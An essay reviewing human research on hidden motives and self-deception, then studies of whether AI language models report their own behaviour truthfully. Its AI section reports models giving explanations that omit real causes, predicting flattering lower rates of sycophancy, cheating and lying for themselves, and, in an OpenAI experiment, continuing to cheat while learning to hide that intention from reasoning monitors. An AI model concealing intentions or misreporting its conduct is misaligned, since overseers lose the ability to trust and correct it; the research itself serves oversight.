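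The researchers decided which articles went in the swimsuit issue, so the students' tastes in journalism can't explain why both groups preferred whatever it contained. This result is much closer to Simler and Hanson's claim than the detergent study is, because the students left out the obvious motive and gave a more respectable one. Their sincerity is less certain. Time reports that they believed what they said, but a student who knew he wanted to look at the pictures might have given the same answer. Chance and Norton had earlier found that people who made embarrassing choices later forgot which criteria they had claimed to use, but a knowing liar might forget them too.

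In *I read Playboy for the articles*, Chance and Norton also differ from Simler and Hanson on who the audience for invented reasons is. They hold that people care as much about thinking of themselves as good, fair and logical as about convincing others. If so, the students would have had a reason to flatter themselves even if nobody had asked.

### Does self-deception persuade?

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested Trivers's idea with beliefs about ability. They gave 288 people an intelligence test and put them into groups of four. Half the participants learned that they could earn €15 by convincing other participants, who acted as employers in interviews, that they had done well. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated their chance of being in the top two of their group. The payment rule rewarded honest estimates, so exaggerating would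 have cost them money.

Two of every four people must be in the top two, so the true average chance was 50 per cent. Those expecting to persuade an employer estimated their chance at 62.0 per cent on average, and the others at 57.8 per cent. The difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049), and was no longer significant if the researchers excluded one very pessimistic member of the second group. They repeated the comparison with 400 new people and found a larger difference, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent (*p* = 0.006).

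They also tested whether confidence helps. Before the interviews, a computer showed each candidate a black or red ball. Candidates in the top two had a 75 per cent chance of seeing a black ball, and the others had a 25 per cent chance, so some people received misleading news by luck. Each candidate then told an employer only how likely they thought they were to be in the top two, and the employer earned more by judging accurately. For every percentage point of confidence that luck had added, the employer's estimate rose by 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 points after allowing for the number the candidate had stated, so employers were probably also responding to the candidate's manner.

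Candidates misled by the ball were honestly mistaken, so this second result shows that sincere overconfidence persuades people, whatever caused it. The employers may also have been unusually easy to fool. In a third of the sessions, employers first had a three-minute lesson in spotting lies, and these employers seemed to respond to real performance instead of confidence. But a fault in the randomisation left very few misled candidates in those sessions, which makes the result hard to interpret.

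Other experiments have mostly produced similar results. In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some people to judge their own test performance accurately and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others overestimated themselves more and looked for information in a way that brought them more good news. Their extra confidence made them more persuasive. Outside the laboratory, in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, Lamba and Nityananda (2014) found that observers overrated overconfident people and underrated underconfident ones. This is only a correlation, and a trait such as extraversion could produce both the confidence and the good ratings.

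Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, found that people who lied well in a group game were no more self-deceptive on personality measures. This seems to contradict Simler and Hanson's argument, but the game tested deliberate lying, which self-deception is supposed to make unnecessary.

Schwardmann and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied two international debating competitions that assigned speakers to a side at random. Before the debate began, speakers already found factual claims that helped their side more believable and were more willing to donate to charities that matched it. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the results in several ways and confirmed all the findings. A more serious challenge is that the speakers' beliefs may have changed simply because they spent their preparation time looking for arguments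 on one side and found them convincing.

In *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, Zhang and Rand (2024) designed an experiment to separate these explanations. They compared people paid to write a persuasive message about a social issue with people paid only to summarise the arguments for one side. If summarising changes beliefs just as much, we don't need to assume that people deceive themselves in order to persuade. Their 2025 paper on the question is titled *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception*. The same explanation could apply to the intelligence test, since someone preparing to impress an employer may think mostly about the puzzles that went well.

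Even if Trivers is right about all these cases, they concern abilities and opinions rather than motives. Simler and Hanson distinguish the Cheerleader, who believes something to make others believe it, from the Cheater, who sincerely denies having a bad motive. The overconfident candidates were Cheerleaders. It is the Cheater who gives counterfeit reasons, and none of these experiments tested whether sincerely denying a selfish motive helps people get away with acting on it.

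### Other explanations

Respectable reasons may also come to mind simply because people hear them so often. Parents have often heard that an early bedtime is good for children, so that reason comes to mind easily, without any part of the mind having to hide anything. This explanation fits the bedtime example well but has trouble explaining the magazine example. Everyone knows that young men might buy a swimsuit issue for the pictures, so a student relying on common beliefs should have thought of that reason first.

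In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) argues that people can learn from their own behaviour by rationalising it. Instinct, habit and social norms often lead people to act sensibly without reasoning. A person who works out which beliefs and desires would have made an action rational, and adopts them, can use them in later reasoning. In Cushman's example, a baby draws back from a steep drop by instinct and concludes that heights are dangerous. The baby had no such belief when it moved, so the belief is a false explanation of the movement, but it is true and useful.

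This could explain why people come to believe their own stories. Cushman cites an experiment in which people who wrongly thought they had chosen Greece over Thailand for a holiday began to like Greece more. A student who picked the swimsuit issue might also have come to prefer long articles. But the theory doesn't explain why he would cite the articles rather than the pictures, since wanting to see the pictures would have made his choice just as rational. Cushman accepts that people sometimes rationalise to look better and says that his account need not compete with others, though some of his critics think it should. The 26 commentaries on *Rationalization is rational* include one titled "Rationalizations primarily serve reputation management, not decision making", and another whose title describes the evidence for rationalisation as exaggerated.

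In *Post hoc ergo propter hoc*, Summers (2017) finds two benefits in sincere rationalisation. The pressure to be consistent helps people work out which reasons are good to act on, and rationalising prompts them to find a meaningful pattern in choices that were merely permissible. For example, someone who refuses an invitation out of laziness but says that she keeps Sundays for her family may start keeping them for her family. This benefit doesn't require her original reason to be true, and it is compatible with Simler and Hanson's account of why she gave it.

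A version of the observer comparison could help separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the magazine experiment and ask observers why the students chose as they did. If common beliefs supply the reasons, students and observers should mention the pictures equally often. If students mention them less often than observers do, the students are either lying or deceiving themselves. The researchers could then pay students for private answers that match the measured effect of the pictures on their choices. Liars would have a reason to answer accurately, while students who had deceived themselves would still be wrong.

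To test the Press Secretary itself, the researchers would need to compare a shameful motive with an innocent one that was equally easy to notice. Simler and Hanson's theory predicts that people will be worse at reporting the shameful one, even when they are paid to be right. Cushman's theory predicts that people will adopt a reason and let it guide their later choices whether or not the motive is shameful.

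### Are hidden motives too easy to allege?

Without tests of this kind, it is hard to see what would count against an allegation of hidden motives. An admission of selfishness confirms the theory, but a denial fits it too, because a Press Secretary would be expected to deny it. An outsider who claims to see the real motive is also relying on a causal theory, here that people are usually selfish. Nisbett and Wilson's observers made the same mistakes as the people they were judging, and a cynical observer has no better access to motives than they had. Even Hanson's conclusion that he wants prestige is a self-report inferred from his own annoyance.

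Simler and Hanson's main reply is that hidden motives explain patterns of behaviour that stated motives don't. They argue, for example, that if education were mainly about learning, students wouldn't be pleased when a teacher cancels a class, and more people would sit in on lectures at Stanford without enrolling. In their view, students mainly want a credential that shows employers how able and hard-working they are. A review on the blog Nintil accepts that education works largely this way but denies that anyone's motives are hidden, since students readily say that they go to university to get a job. Few people sit in on Stanford's lectures, according to the review, because most don't know they can and because they would have no proof of their learning to show an employer. The review attributes many of the book's other puzzles about education and medicine to ignorance, bad incentives and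 inertia.

This is a good objection to inferring motives from institutions. A university can reward credentials more than learning without any student being deceived about why they are there. The objection has less force against the magazine experiment, whose design showed that the students' stated reasons were false. Simler and Hanson say they expect most readers to accept only about 70 per cent of their claims, and admit they have probably been selective with their evidence. They want to show that hidden motives are common and important, but an experiment in which most students choose a swimsuit issue can't establish how common such motives are.

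## What AI models say about their own behaviour

Researchers can rarely check a person's account of a motive, because they can't observe the motive or repeat the decision without it. An AI language model's account is easier to test, because researchers can change one detail of the question and run the same model again, or alter its internal state and know exactly what they altered.

A language model produces text piece by piece, each time computing what should come next from everything in the conversation so far. If a user asks why it gave an answer, it produces the explanation in the same way, so the explanation isn't guaranteed to describe the computation behind the answer. The explanation can still be right, because the model can draw on internal states it computed for the earlier text, which may carry information about the real cause.

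Models report on themselves in three main ways. They can write out reasoning before an answer, which can help cause the answer because the model computes the rest of its text partly from that reasoning. They can explain an answer afterwards, too late for the explanation to have caused it, like P.S.'s remark about the chicken shed. They can also predict what they would do in another situation. A model could be good at one of these and bad at another.

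The early findings were mostly discouraging. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then became more likely to choose A on later questions, but their written reasoning gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added hints to questions and found that models often used a hint without acknowledging it. Another Anthropic team traced how a Claude model added two numbers. The model estimated the sum along one path and worked out the last digit along another, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. People describe addition the same way, so a causal theory learned from human writing would produce the same answer.

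### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, effectively ran the observer comparison on AI models. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, on topics such as demographic bias, cheating on tasks, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. The 12 model entries came from six labs and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Three models counted twice, once with written reasoning switched on and once without.

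Blandfort and Pawar used evaluations that each had many conditions. In the evaluation of sycophancy, the tendency to put agreeing with users ahead of accuracy, each condition was an exam subject. For each subject, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back. They then asked the model to predict its rate for each subject, and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

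| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, from its own record in other conditions | +0.19 |
| A different model reading that record | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, from the exact test items | +0.24 |
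| The model on AI agents in general, from the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, from the exact test items | +0.35 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. The gap between +0.24 and +0.28 could be chance, and a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour only 0.02 better than other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar think that models learn a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that nothing in training rewards a model for keeping track of its own tendencies. The readers of the job applicant's file similarly reported influences that any outsider would have guessed.

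Part of the poor result may be denial rather than ignorance. The correlation measures whether a model ranks the conditions correctly, so a model that gives the same figure every time scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would never cave in to a user on any subject. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, the average correlation rose from +0.04 to +0.22. The models evidently had some relevant knowledge that they didn't report when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar can't fully separate not knowing from misreporting, and the same problem arises with the students who chose the swimsuit issue.

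The models also predicted better behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 0.15 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. In the test of ability, where a high score is good, asking about "you" instead of agents in general raised the prediction. A model could be right to expect that it will behave better than average, but the models' predictions for themselves were also 0.19 lower on average than their actual rates. Blandfort and Pawar added the comparison with agents in general after seeing the final test results, so it carries less weight than their planned analyses, but they had predicted beforehand that models would understate their own rates.

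This study tests predictions of how often a model does something, so it provides little evidence about explanations of single acts. A person may know why they gave in to pressure this morning even if they can't say how often they do.

### Evidence of real access

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, found that on much smaller questions, models predicted their own behaviour clearly better than another model did. They fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) to answer questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" without writing the response first. They compared each model's predictions about itself with those of a different model trained on the same facts about it. Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent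 of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6 per cent of the time.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with more training, without showing it any predictions about the new behaviour. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. They suspect that the model silently works out its response and then reads off the second character. That would explain why models couldn't predict the tone of a film review they would write, since a review is too long to work out this way. Llama also had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy, with 74.5 per cent of its predictions correct, compared with 76.5 per cent of GPT-4o's predictions about Llama.

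Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that comparing two different models is a weak test of introspection. A model may predict its own behaviour better than a dissimilar model can simply because its predictions and behaviour share the same quirks. The researchers tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random starting point of their training. For each model, they compared the probabilities it gave to pairs of sentences with its answers when asked which sentence was better English. After accounting for how similar two models were, they found that a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than another model's.

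No human study has had an observer this close to the subject. Morris and colleagues could only match observers to choosers on characteristics such as age and race. Song and colleagues have shown that Binder's result needs to be tested against a closer observer. They have not shown that it is wrong, because they asked about grammar and did not train their models to predict themselves.

Binder's result and Blandfort and Pawar's also conflict less than they first appear to. A model can compute the second character of a reply on the spot, but no single computation contains the rate at which it does something across hundreds of situations. As Blandfort and Pawar suggest, the model may therefore have no such rate available to report.

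### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Predicting an output is different from knowing what caused it. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested models' knowledge of causes with a method that Morris, a co-author, had used on people choosing homes. They invented 100 characters and gave each a different kind of choice and random weights for five attributes of the options. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat and might strongly prefer low ceilings. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of the characters' choices without showing the models the weights.

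In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how heavily they had weighed each attribute when choosing for a character. The reports correlated at .54 and .50 with the weights implied by the models' choices. The original models, which had not trained on the choices, scored .10 and −.01, so the trained models could not have answered from common sense. The researchers next trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to the .80 that Morris and colleagues found in one group of people. They also rose for choices that the experimenters had not shaped, from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for the smaller model.

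Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. The models may have learned to describe Macbeth's tastes as they learned to choose like him, and so described them without introspecting.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tracked a 32-billion-parameter model as it learned. Early in training, its choices followed the intended weights well (.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (.25), so for a time the model acted consistently on preferences it could not describe. Later the figures were .92 and .83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences.

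The researchers also built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well but differed in how accurately they reported on their choices, and estimated which internal components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two patterns are the same, the accurate models averaged .34 and the inaccurate ones .08. This is better evidence of access than accuracy alone, because it suggests that a true report uses some of the same components as the choice. However, the evidence comes from one artificial kind of decision, and the smaller models in the same family did not become good reporters under ordinary training.

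### Planting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) supplied the cause himself, as the split-brain experimenters did, but inside the model. He recorded the internal activity that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time, and they almost never reported a thought when he had injected nothing. When he injected the capitals, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought at once, before its own writing could have revealed the concept, and linked it to loudness or shouting. Lindsey stresses that failures are still "the norm".

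Lindsey also put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked about it. The model called the word an accident, but when he had injected the concept of bread beforehand, it accepted the word as intentional. This resembles the experiments with swapped photographs, except that here the experimenter could change the subject's earlier state as well as the outcome. The model's answer depended on that earlier state, so it wasn't just a guess from the transcript. But the claim that the word was intentional was still false, since Lindsey had chosen it.

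Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. With the injection in the best place, Qwen detected it in 54 per cent of trials and Llama in 32 per cent, but neither named the right concept more than 14 per cent of the time. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8 per cent of those guesses were "apple". The model detects that something is unusual but then makes up what it was, which Lederman and Mahowald compare with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

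Reports of injected thoughts are hard to interpret. Under one strong injection, Qwen also agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still believe the effect is genuine because Qwen reported injected thoughts more often than that. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5 per cent and correct naming to 71.2 per cent, with no false alarms.

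### Explaining a single answer

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, came closest to testing how well a model can answer "Why did you do that?" about a single act. They asked a model how its answer would change if they removed one cue from the prompt, then removed the cue to check the prediction. The cue was a hint in an exam question, the use of the first or third person to describe a moral dispute, or the role a user claimed when making a request.

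The researchers trained the model on correct explanations of its original behaviour and penalised changes in that behaviour. The behaviour changed somewhat anyway, so some of the explanations in the training data became out of date. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time in the exam task, 82 per cent in the moral disputes and 63 per cent in the requests. A model that had only memorised the training explanations would have kept describing its old behaviour.

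When Guo and colleagues left out the penalty, the model described its earlier behaviour better than its current behaviour. This may explain why Blandfort and Pawar, who also fine-tuned models on the models' own records, found that the models partly described how they used to behave. Guo and colleagues' questions also helped the model a lot by naming the cue. Someone asked an ordinary "why?" has to find the cause themselves, and the stocking study suggests that people may never consider the right one.

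### Confession after the fact

Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. After most sessions, Lee told the model who had written each answer and asked it to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, and no other model did so in more than a fifth. Yet when shown the answers without extra context, DeepSeek was the least accurate of the six, at 23 per cent where guessing would give 33, and the most confident on average, at 88 per cent. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult 90 per cent of the time.

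Lee concludes that such explanations are a genre of plausible text, not reports of the process behind the judgement. But DeepSeek's confession may well have been true, since something like a stereotype would produce exactly these errors. However, DeepSeek confessed after seeing the right answers, when any observer could have made the same diagnosis, so the confession is no evidence that it had access to the process behind its judgement. The confession also couldn't have improved DeepSeek's other answers, because each session started afresh. The study used only three texts, and its word count doesn't separate self-blame from other uses of the word.

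Reports about a model's current state can be just as hard to interpret. In Szeider (2026), *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, four models worked on an impossible task and rated their discomfort from 1 to 7 at every step. They could call a tool that did nothing for the task but was described as relieving "processing strain". After they called it, their ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, although no run succeeded. Szeider allows that the ratings could accurately reflect some internal state that the description had changed, as when a patient actually feels better after a sugar pill. Even so, they would be a poor guide to how the task was going.

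### How training can slant an account

An experiment at OpenAI shows one way a slant like the flattering shift that Blandfort and Pawar measured can arise. In *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed that it meant to cheat on a task. Under strong pressure of this kind, the model kept cheating but learned to hide its intention. The researchers recommend against putting such pressure on models' written reasoning.

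The model was penalised for revealing plans to cheat, and it learned to leave them out. Simler and Hanson describe shame as having a similar role in people. In the OpenAI experiment, the researchers applied the penalty themselves, so nobody has to infer it. The experiment shows that the model omitted its plans, but not whether it would have denied cheating if asked.

The slant in a model's account of its own behaviour has a different origin from the slant in a person's. Simler and Hanson's Press Secretary exists because our ancestors gained by avoiding blame. A model's slant comes from the text it learned from and the behaviour its developers rewarded. Much of that text presents AI assistants as helpful and harmless, and a developer who wants a harmless model may reward it for describing itself that way. The slant can therefore differ between models, and developers can reduce it or make it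 worse without meaning to.

### Checking the account

The other large difference is that researchers can check a model's explanation more thoroughly than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't make a shopper forget the first choice and choose again from the same stockings in a different order, but researchers can routinely do the equivalent with a model. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that sycophancy is often invisible in a single answer and becomes clear when researchers repeat the question but change the opinion the user expresses. They propose testing self-descriptions in the same way, by checking whether what a model says about itself is consistent with what it does across many inputs.

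Changing an input shows whether a cue mattered but not how it worked. Researchers have to look inside the model to find that out. One recent method trains one copy of the model to translate the model's internal activity into English and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the translation. The translation counts as a success if the rebuilt activity is close to the original. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an internal state while being wrong about what the state does. They compare this with people whose introspective reports don't match the processes that govern their behaviour.

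Researchers prefer to test an explanation of a model's behaviour by changing the model's internal activity. When Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its internal activity suggested that it represented Texas as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". When they replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento".
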